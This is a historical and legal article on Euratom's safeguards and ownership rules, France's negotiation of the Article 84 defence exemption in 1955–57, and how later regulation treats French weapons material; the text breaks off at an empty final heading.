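# Military exemptions from Euratom ownership and safeguards, and French weapons material

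## Nuclear material, Euratom and what is at issue

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is an international organisation that Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded in 1957 to build up a civil nuclear industry together. Its treaty makes the Community the legal owner of the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil plants, whoever holds it, and requires the Community's executive, the Commission, to check that holders use nuclear material as declared. Some material intended for defence is exempt from both rules. France insisted on this exemption in the treaty talks of 1955 to 1957, and later built a nuclear arsenal while remaining a full member.

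### From natural uranium to weapons material

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, according to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world (IAEA, 2022). Uranium-235 is the useful isotope because it is fissile, meaning that slow neutrons can split it. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can lead to a chain reaction.

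Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Many plants do this with centrifuges, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* explains that each round of spinning removes a little of the uranium-238. Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is called low-enriched uranium and is the usual fuel of power stations. Uranium with 20 per cent or more is called highly enriched uranium. Any highly enriched uranium can be used in a weapon, but weapon builders mostly use 90 per cent or more because they then need less of it and can make the warhead smaller.

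A plant that enriches uranium for power stations has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, although those percentages suggest otherwise. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a typical level for power-station fuel, the plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms. To get from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. This calculation ignores the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste, and counting atoms is a crude measure of effort, but real plants show the same pattern.

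Plutonium is obtained differently. It occurs in nature only in traces, but any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel produces it. A uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which is also fissile. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, until a reprocessing plant separates it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* summarises the two routes as mining, processing and enriching uranium, or irradiating it in a reactor and reprocessing the spent rods. Irradiating thorium produces another fissile isotope, uranium-233.

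Separated plutonium can be used in a bomb or returned to a power station as mixed oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. The IAEA classes even this fuel as "direct-use" material because a weapon builder would need only chemical processing and metalwork, not further enrichment or irradiation. The IAEA's planning figures put the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. They put the time needed to make weapon components at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These times assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the rest of the weapon is ready.

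Getting enough fissile material is the hardest step for a would-be weapon state, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021), which is why enrichment and reprocessing attract much more attention than mines or power stations. The Center says the difficulty is that civil and military programmes use the same materials, processes and technologies. A can of plutonium oxide does not show what its holder intends to do with it. Keeping civil material in civil use therefore requires tracking how much there is and where it goes, and comparing that with what the holder has declared. This accounting, reporting and inspection is called safeguards.

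### What Euratom's institutions do

The six founders signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, and it entered into force on 1 January 1958. Its main purpose was to develop nuclear industry, not to control arms. Article 1 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Community the task of raising living standards through the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries", and Article 2 lists tasks including research, radiation protection, investment and a common market in nuclear equipment. Euratom is still legally a separate organisation, but it has the same member states as the European Union and shares most of its institutions. It had its own Commission until 1967; since then a single Commission has served all the European Communities.

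The Commission runs the safeguards and, under Article 77, must satisfy itself that users do not divert ores, source materials (mainly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) or special fissile materials from their declared uses. The treaty defines special fissile materials as plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Under Article 197, uranium is enriched if its fissile share exceeds the natural level, so the category includes both fresh power-station fuel enriched to 4 per cent and weapons-grade metal.

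Operators have to describe their installations to the Commission and keep records of what they use and produce. A new regulation on these duties has applied since 6 July 2025. The European Commission (2025) described the regulation's aim as guaranteeing the peaceful use of civil nuclear materials. The limit to civil materials comes from Article 84, which exempts certain material intended for defence from safeguards. Article 77 itself does not use the word "civil".

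Within that limit, the Commission's powers are strong for an international body. Its inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, who must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission may issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. It can take a member state that ignores its instructions directly to the Court. Its sanctions against companies range from a warning to the removal of their nuclear material, and include placing a company under outside administration for up to four months.

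*Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, a paper on the enforcement of these rules, credits this combination of powers for the fact that no major case of diversion has come to light since 1958. That record is respectable, but it can only cover material that the inspectors were allowed to see.

The Euratom Supply Agency has a right of option on nuclear material produced in the Community, so a producer must offer its output to the Agency before using, transferring or storing it. The Agency also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, whether the material comes from inside or outside the Community. If it refuses a contract, the company can appeal to the Commission, which supervises the Agency and can veto its decisions. Such appeals have been few, and according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* the Commission has upheld the Agency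 each time.

The Agency's purpose is fair access to fuel. It may not discriminate between users because of what they plan to do with the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by an outside supplier. For services such as enrichment, unlike for the material itself, the Agency only monitors transactions, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Contract management*. Its current concerns are about energy, and it reports that its advisory committee revived a working group on security of supply in June 2026.

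The Court of Justice settles disputes about what the treaty means. It hears cases that the Commission brings against states and appeals that companies bring against sanctions. Such an appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. The Court therefore has the last word on how far Euratom's powers extend, including over anything a government calls military.

### Supply, title and inspection

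Euratom's ownership of plutonium is a matter of legal title, and the treaty does not create a European vault to store the material. Article 2 of the Euratom Treaty lists the supply of nuclear fuels, the supervision of nuclear materials and the ownership of special fissile materials as separate tasks, and each has its own chapter with its own limits. The supply powers cover who may obtain material and on what contract, ownership determines whose property it is in law, and inspectors check what the holder does with it.

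The three often apply together, but they can come apart:

| Material | Supply Agency's option and contract rights | Community ownership | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium fuel for a power station | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural uranium | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small research quantities of enriched uranium that the Commission exempts under Article 74 | No, the Agency only receives notice | Yes | Yes |
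| Enriched uranium from outside the Community that a plant inside processes and sends back out | No, the Agency only receives notice | No | Yes |

Safeguards have the widest scope of the three, and ownership depends on them. Under Article 86, the Community owns special fissile materials that "are subject to the safeguards". If a batch of plutonium leaves the safeguards system for a defence purpose, the Community therefore loses ownership of it as well as the right to inspect it. Safeguards do not depend on ownership, since the Commission also inspects natural uranium, which the Community does not own.

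Ownership also gives the Community fewer rights than an owner would normally have. Article 87 gives the lawful holder an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's obligations, so an electricity company can load Community-owned fuel into its reactor and burn it without asking the Community. Most of the practical control over that fuel comes from the rules on supply and inspection.

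### The IAEA and the two classes of state

Euratom is a regional system, and a worldwide one developed alongside it. The IAEA's Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, a few months before the Euratom Treaty. At first the IAEA applied safeguards mainly to particular projects or supplies, or where a state asked for them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, made inspection a general duty for most countries.

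It did so by dividing its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon State is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five members that meet this definition are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France qualifies through its first test, in Algeria in 1960, which made it the fourth nuclear-armed state according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *France*. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon State, which promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The treaty text, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), lets these states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or together with other states. Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members concluded theirs jointly.

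The nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on their weapons or help other countries to get them, but they have no duty to accept inspection. All five have nonetheless offered some or all of their civil plants and material for inspection, and the IAEA selects which to inspect. One reason, according to the IAEA, is that non-nuclear states feared inspections would burden their own industries but not competitors in the weapon states.

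France stayed outside this treaty for more than two decades. President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that it would sign, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) attributed its earlier resistance to its desire for an independent nuclear force. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993) records the French accession on 3 August 1992. China had joined that March, according to the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992), so France was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to join. France therefore had no commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for its first 34 years in Euratom, although its civil material was subject to Euratom safeguards from the start.

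The two systems also check for different things. In a non-nuclear-weapon State, the IAEA checks whether material has been diverted from peaceful use to make a bomb. The Commission checks whether users have departed from the use they declared, and Article 84 forbids it to discriminate between users according to that use. Using material in a weapon is therefore not automatically a breach of Euratom's rules.

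### Derogation and scope exclusion

Laws can exempt armies and security services through a derogation or a scope exclusion, and the difference affects what a court can review. Under a derogation, the law still applies but excuses a breach if a condition is met. An ambulance driver who exceeds the speed limit on an emergency call relies on a derogation, and a judge can ask afterwards whether there really was an emergency. Under a scope exclusion, the law does not apply at all. Someone who drives just as fast on a private racetrack needs no excuse because traffic law does not cover the track, and a judge can ask little more than where the law's scope ends.

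Article 96 of the Euratom Treaty contains a clear derogation. Member states must open skilled nuclear jobs to one another's citizens, within the limits that public policy, public security or public health require. A government that rejects a foreign engineer on security grounds is still acting under the treaty and may have to defend its decision. The defence exemption is harder to classify. Article 84 is in the safeguards chapter and mentions only safeguards, so it is unclear whether military activity is also exempt from the treaty's other chapters, such as the one on health protection. The Commission and member governments eventually took their disagreement over this question to the Court of Justice.

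Euratom is an early example of a civilian custodian, a body that owns or controls a dangerous material for civil purposes only. A reactor operator in Belgium or Italy that defies Euratom can lose its fuel. In France, Euratom's authority covers the power stations but not the weapons stockpile, although both depend on the same physics and the same kinds of plant. The issue is what a civilian custodian controls if a member's most dangerous material lies outside its authority.

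## How France kept its weapons option in the 1955–57 treaty talks

Two events of 1954 set the terms of the Euratom talks. In August the French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a common European army, partly because influential people in France thought it would prevent the country from building nuclear weapons. In October the Western allies agreed to let West Germany rearm under the Paris Agreements. As part of that settlement, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that his country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, a promise France did not make. Gunnar Skogmar (1999) points out in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* that Adenauer left a way out of the German promise by tying it to the legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from its commitments.

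Any European atomic treaty therefore had to pass a French parliament that would not give up nuclear weapons, and it also had to be acceptable to the German government, which had already renounced them.

### What France wanted in 1955

The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state agency for nuclear research, at first disliked the idea of a European community. Étienne Deschamps writes in *L'Euratom et les projets militaires de la France* that its leaders feared having to share France's scientific lead with other countries. Its administrator general, Pierre Guillaumat, put the military programme first. The French five-year plan of 1952 aimed for an eventual output of 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, in theory enough for six to eight bombs.

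The CEA changed its position because it wanted an enrichment plant. The United States would sell uranium-235 only in small quantities, at a high price and at too low an enrichment for weapons. Building a plant was a huge undertaking. Skogmar notes that the American plants consumed about 12 per cent of all the electricity produced in the United States in 1956. At the end of 1954 the CEA asked Britain for the technology. The British were keen because they hoped to sell reactors in exchange, but American objections forced them to refuse in February 1955.

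A month later France's National Defence Committee adopted a position that hardly changed over the next two years. It approved some national work on military uses and ruled out a European nuclear force. It also told the foreign minister to seek a European atomic organisation, because France could not carry out a complete civil and military programme alone. The CEA hoped that its neighbours would help pay for power stations and an enrichment plant. France could then spend more of its own money on weapons, provided that Euratom had no control over them.

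Andreini (2000) asks in the subtitle of *EURATOM* whether the Community was "an instrument to achieve a nuclear deterrent". For the CEA it was, though indirectly. The German historian Werner Abelshauser, as summarised in Lobster's *Historical Notes*, goes further and argues that leaders in both Paris and Bonn saw Euratom as a way to develop nuclear weapons. The Defence Committee's decision of March 1955 counts against that reading, at least for the French side during the treaty talks. France, West Germany and Italy did discuss joint weapons development, but Skogmar dates those discussions to 1957 and 1958.

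### Monnet's peaceful community

Jean Monnet, who was leaving the presidency of the European Coal and Steel Community's executive, wanted a different Euratom. He became the chief promoter of Euratom, though he may not have invented the idea. *A European Atomic Energy Community* (1997), published by CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg, traces the idea to senior French officials, while Skogmar cites rival claims that it came from an American diplomat in Paris or from Louis Armand, a director at the CEA. Monnet thought the American nuclear umbrella protected Europe well enough, and he gathered party and trade union leaders from the six countries into an Action Committee for the United States of Europe.

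On 18 January 1956 this committee called for a supranational body that would own all nuclear fuel, have the sole right to buy it and serve only peaceful purposes. The Paris newspaper Combat reported the proposal under the headline *La Communauté atomique européenne aura des fins exclusivement pacifiques* (1956), or "The European atomic community will have exclusively peaceful aims". Under this plan, a member government could not lawfully make a bomb from plutonium it held, because it would not own the material and could use it only for civil purposes.

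The *Memorandum on the development of nuclear energy for exclusively peaceful purposes* (1956), which survives in Monnet's papers and which archivists attribute to the French foreign ministry, makes the case for renouncing the bomb. It estimates that by 1965 France could have about one-hundredth as many bombs as the United States or the Soviet Union. It argues that such a small force would add nothing to the protection the American stockpile already gave, and would probably lead Germany to build bombs too. It also argues that European countries had the most to gain from worldwide control of atomic energy, because a few bombs could destroy France or Germany but only a small part of either superpower. They would have more moral authority to press for that control, it adds, if they kept to peaceful uses themselves.

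The day after the memorandum of 23 January, General Pierre Billotte, defence minister in the outgoing government, argued the opposite in a top-secret *Letter from Pierre Gaston Billotte to Edgar Faure (Paris, 24 January 1956)*. Billotte admitted that a decision to build the bomb was not imminent, but he refused to give up the option while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went on making weapons. Giving it up, he argued, would leave France dependent on its allies for essential arms and with little influence in their councils. He also warned that in a war, the nuclear powers might spare one another's territory for fear of reprisal and fight on other countries' territory instead.

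Billotte also argued that renouncing nuclear weapons could itself lead to a German bomb. France would give up the advantage it held over Germany under the Paris Agreements, and if it later changed its mind, it would have no good grounds for stopping Germany from doing the same. Monnet's side, by contrast, expected a French bomb to lead to a German one.

The American ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, thought the chance that France would permanently renounce nuclear weapons was "extremely slight". He advised Washington to stay out of the argument, because any sign of American support for renunciation would end any prospect of it. Monnet gave the Americans the same advice, though he was more hopeful.

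### Spaak's moratorium

Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, chaired the committee that the six governments created at the Messina conference in June 1955 to prepare the treaties. In his memoirs, *Combats inachevés*, Spaak (1969) recalls that the French foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, took him aside that autumn and warned him that the French parliament would never pass a treaty that stood in the way of military development. Another French politician, Félix Gaillard, told him the same. Spaak had to look for a compromise, against his own convictions.

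The report by Spaak's committee, published in April 1956, dealt only with peaceful uses. By then a French press campaign against the project had begun, and the Gaullist politician Michel Debré had accused Spaak in the newspaper *Combat* of digging France's grave. Spaak did not answer him but wrote to the other five foreign ministers with a personal suggestion. The archive copy of his letter, *Lettre de Paul-Henri Spaak aux ministres des Affaires étrangères* (1956), is dated 26 April, while his memoirs give 24 April. Deschamps dates the proposal to May 1955, which cannot be right because Spaak's committee did not yet exist.

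Spaak proposed that the six states stop making nuclear weapons for a fixed period, whose length he left open. The ban would cover tactical shells as well as strategic bombs, although a state could still receive weapons from an ally. The Council of Ministers could unanimously lift the ban if circumstances changed. After the period, a state could make weapons only if at least two other members agreed. Euratom would then supply the fuel and apply the same rules and inspections to weapons work as to other uses. If fuel ran short, the state would have to take its weapons material from its civil share, unless the Council unanimously granted it more.

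This would have been a derogation from the rule of peaceful use, and a state that wanted one would have needed the consent of others and stayed under inspection. Spaak warned his colleagues that if some states were instead free to use material for military purposes, the whole system of purchasing and control could become ineffective and therefore useless.

The US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had similarly suggested in February that countries without nuclear weapons might hold off for about five years while the existing powers tried to disarm. Skogmar thinks this may have influenced Spaak. The State Department privately favoured the moratorium, partly because it would postpone German complaints of discrimination, but told its diplomats to say that the matter was for Europeans to decide.

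### Mollet and the National Assembly

Guy Mollet, the French Socialist leader, belonged to Monnet's committee, whose members had pledged to defend a purely peaceful Euratom before their governments and parliaments. He became prime minister two weeks after the committee's resolution, and his cabinet was divided over the bomb. When the six foreign ministers met in Venice at the end of May, the French offered Spaak's moratorium as a starting point. Skogmar attributes its appeal to its vagueness, which let the government put off its internal quarrel.

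The Assembly debated Euratom on four days between 5 and 11 July 1956. To avoid a repeat of 1954, the government wanted to know before signing anything whether a treaty could win a majority. Armand spoke for the government on the first day, and in his *Exposé de Louis Armand sur la politique nucléaire de la France* (1956) stressed the importance of European cooperation. The deputies, however, wanted guarantees on military matters.

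Ministers gave guarantees, which the French foreign ministry listed in a telegram to its embassies on 13 July (Ministère français des Affaires étrangères, 1956). France would renounce exploding a bomb only for the period in which it would be unable to explode one anyway, and military research would continue during that time. Afterwards, France could decide on its own to end the renunciation and would only have to consult its partners first.

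Very little of Spaak's proposal remained in the French version. Spaak had asked states to stop making nuclear weapons and to get the agreement of two other states before starting again. The French text ruled out a test that France could not yet carry out, and it gave no other state a vote.

The Assembly approved the project by 332 votes to 186, according to the ministry; Skogmar gives the count as 332 to 181. The ministry concluded that the deputies who voted in favour would ratify a treaty if it matched what ministers had told them. French negotiators could now say with some justification that a stricter treaty would fail in Paris. According to Deschamps, supporters of the military programme also secured a legal device by which the treaty would leave member states free in military matters, except for states that had to give up that freedom because of the war.

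Mollet probably changed his position because he needed votes. He still wanted Euratom, and in his September 1956 *Statement by Guy Mollet to the members of the Action Committee*, he urged Monnet's committee to help establish it soon for the sake of energy independence. His junior foreign minister Maurice Faure, who led the French delegation, spoke openly about the military side. The August 1956 article *Euratom*, in the CVCE's archive, opens with Faure's prediction that an army without atomic technology would be out of date within a few years.

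### The defence minister's list

The French delegation planned to keep military matters out of the treaty. In his *Lettre de Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury à Guy Mollet (Paris, 10 octobre 1956)*, the defence minister told Mollet that this would not work. Military uses affected almost every chapter, he wrote, and adding military clauses later would reopen hard-won bargains on the civil clauses. He said the delegation should make sure that the general clauses either did not hamper military work or contained derogations for it.

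His own demands went chapter by chapter:

- On supply, he wanted the same guarantee for military needs as for civil ones, and the freedom to accept military help from countries outside Euratom.
- On knowledge, France would keep purely military secrets, but would share some secret information with peaceful applications in return for payment and security guarantees.
- On the control of materials, France would declare the quantities of fissile material that it put to military use. It would not accept inspection of how it processed them, because inspectors might learn how it made its weapons.
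- On health, France would follow the treaty's radiation standards in its military work but do the checking itself. Outside inspectors could monitor discharges into water, air and soil, provided that they stayed outside military sites.

This list is more moderate than the politics of the time would suggest. Bourgès-Maunoury would not accept foreign inspectors in military plants, but he was willing to report how much material went into weapons. He also assumed that the health rules would apply to military plants, a question that later went to the Court of Justice.

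He also asked Mollet not to commit to a date for the first test, which he expected in late 1959 or early 1960. This was probably because a five-year ban starting in 1957 would have run until 1962 and delayed the test by at least two years.

### The German objections

West German leaders complained that the French plan broke the principle of equal treatment, on which France and Germany had built the coal and steel community. According to Deschamps, they feared that France would use military secrecy to escape inspections and information exchanges that its partners had to accept, and that those partners would indirectly help French weapons research. The second fear was well founded, since the CEA was counting on that help. At Venice the Germans demanded that military uses come under the same inspection as peaceful ones.

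They also worried about industrial spying. If inspectors could enter every German plant but only some French ones, France might learn about German technology and keep its own secret by labeling it military.

The critics in Bonn wanted different remedies. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, and much of German industry saw Euratom as French state planning and preferred to work with the more advanced Americans and British. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic energy, told officials in Washington that a Euratom without Britain would be five blind members and a half-blind one, France. Skogmar reports that Strauss privately admitted he largely wanted to keep a weapons option open for Germany. The opposition Social Democrats wanted to close that option for both Germany and France. Equal treatment could therefore mean that everyone accepted inspection or that everyone was free to build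 bombs, and Germany's neighbours had good reason to fear the second.

France, meanwhile, demanded strict rules for civil material. Its delegation wanted Euratom to own fissile material and have a monopoly on its supply. It argued that a monopoly would guarantee equal access and make control effective, and that without effective control the Americans would either refuse to cooperate or impose their own inspections. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France's main aims were to prevent Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to secure enough cheap material for French plants. Many Germans suspected that these were France's aims. Only France and Belgium had known uranium deposits, so a German company that could buy only through Euratom would depend on its neighbours for fuel.

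The French reasons were at least partly genuine, because the Americans did care about control. In May 1956 the State Department told the six governments that close cooperation required Euratom to have as much authority over fuel as an owner would have. France thus had American support on ownership, although the US government disliked the French weapons programme.

### Suez and the bargain with Adenauer

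By October 1956 the talks had stalled. West Germany seemed unwilling to accept a special position for France as a nuclear and colonial power, and France was making new demands about the Common Market, the customs union the six countries were also negotiating. Adenauer went ahead with a planned visit to Paris during the Suez crisis, when the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt. On 6 November he and Mollet agreed on the outlines of a compromise on both treaties, as *The Relance Européenne and the Nuclear Dimension of Franco-German Rapprochement* recounts.

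Suez made both men more willing to settle. Deschamps writes that the humiliation convinced France that it needed its own bomb quickly. Reports that Washington planned to reduce its troops in Europe had already made European unity look more urgent to Adenauer, and American treatment of two close allies added to that urgency.

Adenauer accepted that the treaty would allow research leading to a French explosion in four years. He also accepted the supply monopoly in principle and softened the demand for inspection of all nuclear activities. In return, Mollet allowed exceptions to the monopoly and promised to work to complete the two treaties together. This link mattered a great deal to Germany, whose main interest was the Common Market. France had long tried to get Euratom first and leave the Common Market for later.

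Adenauer did not agree to pay for an enrichment plant. An American offer of enriched uranium had already weakened the case for one. In February 1956 President Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for reactors abroad, and in November the US Atomic Energy Commission published low prices for it. France decided to build a plant alone, at great expense. It had kept its freedom to make weapons but lost much of the help that had drawn the CEA to Euratom.

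The French government moved ahead with its nuclear weapons plans before the treaty was concluded. On 30 November the CEA and the ministries for the armed forces and finance agreed to speed up the nuclear programme, including the construction of explosive devices. On 5 December a secret decree set up a committee for military applications within the CEA. Two weeks later officials drew up the specification for a nuclear bomber.

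On 13 and 14 December, the French delegation asked its partners for a guaranteed preferential supply of fissile material for ten years, as an open exception to equality between members. When they objected, it replied that ownership and the monopoly were fundamental and non-negotiable. It then said that a member could buy from outside if Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive or offered on terms that differed from those of the world market.

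### Why the partners gave way

In January 1957 Adenauer accepted that Euratom's control over the use of fissile material would not extend to installations concerned with a member's national defence. Deschamps attributes this to French determination and Adenauer's overriding wish to complete the Common Market. The exemption was formally open to every member, but only France had a weapons programme to which it could apply. France could now see into the whole German nuclear industry, while Germany could see only the part of the French industry that France classed as civil.

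The other four had less at stake. CVCE's *Euratom* (2012) explains that they had neither the wish nor the money to build nuclear weapons and would have preferred a ban, but wanted the negotiations to succeed. Early in 1956 the Italian prime minister had suggested to Adenauer that the five might go ahead without France if necessary, and Dulles thought the threat might sway the French. The five never carried it out, and a Common Market without France would have been a poor substitute for the one they wanted.

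The Americans also refrained from making equal treatment a condition of nuclear cooperation. Skogmar argues that if they had, France would most probably have rejected Euratom and perhaps the Common Market as well. They cared more about tying West Germany to its neighbours by treaty than about stopping the French bomb.

Britain, the one European country with nuclear weapons, was no longer taking part in the talks. O'Driscoll's archival study *Missing the nuclear boat* finds that anxiety about French military ambitions, and about Britain's special relationship with the United States, helped to keep the British out. Without Britain, France had by far the strongest nuclear programme of the negotiating countries.

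The last dispute, over ownership, went to the heads of government and foreign ministers in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957. Earlier that month Dulles had told Spaak that the United States would be happier with common ownership, but did not insist on it. Adenauer gave in after much hesitation. The conference limited common ownership to special fissile materials, and Adenauer obtained the clause that gives holders an unlimited right of use.

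The French government had therefore obtained European ownership of the plutonium in German reactors and national control of the plutonium for its own bombs. The French and German parliaments ratified the treaty in July by large majorities.

Spaak read the final treaty as giving states some freedom to use atomic energy for military purposes in exchange for accepting certain controls, and he did not think it put French weapons work beyond all supervision. By 1969 he thought France was violating the treaty by using this freedom while refusing the controls, and that its partners had let it do so.

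## When material leaves safeguards for defence

The controls that Spaak accused France of refusing are in Chapter 7 (Articles 77 to 85) of the Euratom Treaty. In that chapter, only the last sentence of Article 84 exempts defence material.

### Diversion from the declared use

Under Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, the Commission checks that nuclear material has not been diverted from its "intended uses as declared by the users", so the user sets the standard for the check. Under Article 60, buyers state the intended use when they tell the Supply Agency what they need, along with the quantity, price terms and delivery date.

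Chapter 7 does not require the declared use to be peaceful. An electricity company diverts enriched uranium if it declares it as reactor fuel and secretly sells it to a weapons laboratory. But a laboratory that orders the same uranium and declares it for warheads does not divert it by building them. On a literal reading, the laboratory would break the rule only if it departed from that declared use, for example by secretly selling the uranium to a power station.

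The legal scholar Anna Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, traces the system mainly to trade with the United States, which wanted its nuclear exports kept in civil use. The French delegation had argued in the treaty talks that effective European control would spare the six founders American inspections. Södersten adds that the system was a way to stop West Germany from building a bomb in secret.

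The second part of Article 77, which reflects this history, also requires the Commission to check that users respect the supply rules and any safeguards commitments the Community has made to an outside country or an international organisation. If an agreement with a supplier country requires peaceful use, putting that country's uranium into a weapon breaches Article 77, whatever the user declared.

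The Community's agreement with the IAEA, which the Spanish government publishes as *Acuerdo Salvaguarda*, is an outside commitment of this kind for the non-nuclear-weapon members. If a German company openly declared that its uranium was for a bomb, it would pass the declared-use test but would put the Community in breach of this agreement. For French material that carries no outside commitment, only the declared-use test applies.

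The Commission often describes its task more simply. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) summarises Article 77 as a duty to ensure the non-diversion of "civil nuclear materials" and puts the defence exemption in a footnote. Article 84 exempts only some military material, but this summary suggests that all of it is exempt.

### The Commission's powers

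Safeguards begin with the design of the plant. Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics, and the Commission must approve the chemical process that a reprocessing plant uses on spent fuel. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires operators of new installations to file a complete declaration at least 200 days before the first material is due. Its questionnaire for reactors covers the site's layout, the routes that fuel takes through the site, and the arrangements for seals and cameras.

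Article 79 requires operating records, and the regulation specifies in detail how operators must keep them. The Commission divides each plant into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Operators report changes in grams, normally every month, and count their stock every calendar year. If an area starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 100 and ships 80, the books show 520 kilograms. If the count finds 519.6, the missing 400 grams are "material unaccounted for". Measurement error may explain the difference, so operators must also keep estimates of that error. If an unusual incident may have caused a loss, the operator must send the Commission a special report without delay.

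Article 80 comes closest to giving Euratom physical custody. It lets the Commission require holders to deposit surplus special fissile materials with the Supply Agency or in a store the Commission can supervise, although holders can have them back on request. Södersten lists this among the provisions not applied in practice.

Inspectors check the records under Articles 81 and 82. The Commission consults a state before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers all later visits. The state may send escorts, who must not delay the work. Södersten notes that this power is stronger than the Commission's power to investigate breaches of competition law, because inspectors do not need to suspect wrongdoing. If someone opposes an inspection, the President of the Court of Justice or, in urgent cases, the Commission can order it. National authorities must then make sure that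 the inspectors get in. In 2014 Euratom had 161 inspectors and carried out 1,234 inspections.

If inspectors report an infringement, the Commission can give the state a deadline to end it. If the state misses the deadline, the case can go to the Court without the formal exchange of arguments that comes first in most EU cases. Article 83 lists four sanctions against operators, from mildest to most severe: a warning, the loss of special benefits such as financial or technical assistance, a period under an administrator or board that the Commission and the state appoint together, and the withdrawal of nuclear material.

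These sanctions can apply to both public bodies and private companies, because the treaty's definition of an undertaking applies regardless of legal status. The CEA could therefore face them over its civil material. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction on appeal, so it can change or annul a sanction.

A 1990 case shows how strict the system can be. The German fuel company ANF Lingen sent nuclear material to its American parent by mistake, without declaring the export or recording it in its books. It reported the error as soon as it found out. The Commission still placed part of the company under administration for four months, the second most severe sanction. The company argued that the breach was accidental and already over, and that it had cooperated. In 1993 the Court rejected these arguments and held that any infringement of the rules by an undertaking is serious.

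### The wording of Article 84

The first paragraph of Article 84 bans discrimination based on the intended use of material, so the Commission may not inspect uranium more or less strictly because its holder wants it for weapons. The third paragraph suggests that the ban does cover defence material, though it could have been meant only to put power stations and research laboratories on the same footing. The third paragraph would hardly need to exempt some defence material if safeguards never applied to any of it.

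The second paragraph limits the Commission's powers to the chapter's objectives. An inspector may measure how much plutonium a tank holds but may not use the visit to study a weapon design or a trade secret.

The exemption in the third paragraph applies to materials and does not mention plants or organisations. The material must be intended to meet defence requirements, and it must either be "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose" or, after such processing, be "in accordance with an operational plan, placed or stored in a military establishment". Storage on a military base is therefore not enough by itself. If the navy moved ordinary enriched uranium from a civil store to a base, the uranium would stay under safeguards because nobody had specially processed it.

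This wording leaves much military material under safeguards. Ore, natural uranium and ordinary enriched uranium remain covered even if a defence ministry has bought them for warheads. Separated plutonium that a government has only earmarked for a weapon is also covered. Södersten reports that Leendert Geelhoed, an Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice in a later case, also read the exemption as covering only some defence material. According to a case summary by InforMEA, the Court went further and ruled that the treaty does not apply to military activities at all, but the text of Article 84 has not changed.

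The 2025 regulation uses a different test. Its Article 39 excludes nuclear material that France has "assigned to meet defence requirements". Assigning material is an administrative decision, and France could make it on the day a drum of natural uranium arrives at the port. The regulation would then no longer apply to the drum, although on the wording of Article 84 the drum would still be under safeguards. Article 39 refers only to Article 84's second paragraph, on the limits of the Commission's powers, and does not mention the exemption in the third.

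A regulation cannot override the treaty it is based on. Under the treaty's wording alone, the Commission would still have to guard against diversion of the drum's contents, and its inspectors would still have a right to see them, but the operator would not have to send the reports that make such checks practical. The Court's broader reading of the military exclusion may have removed this conflict by taking the drum outside the treaty as well.

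### One kilogram from import to dismantling

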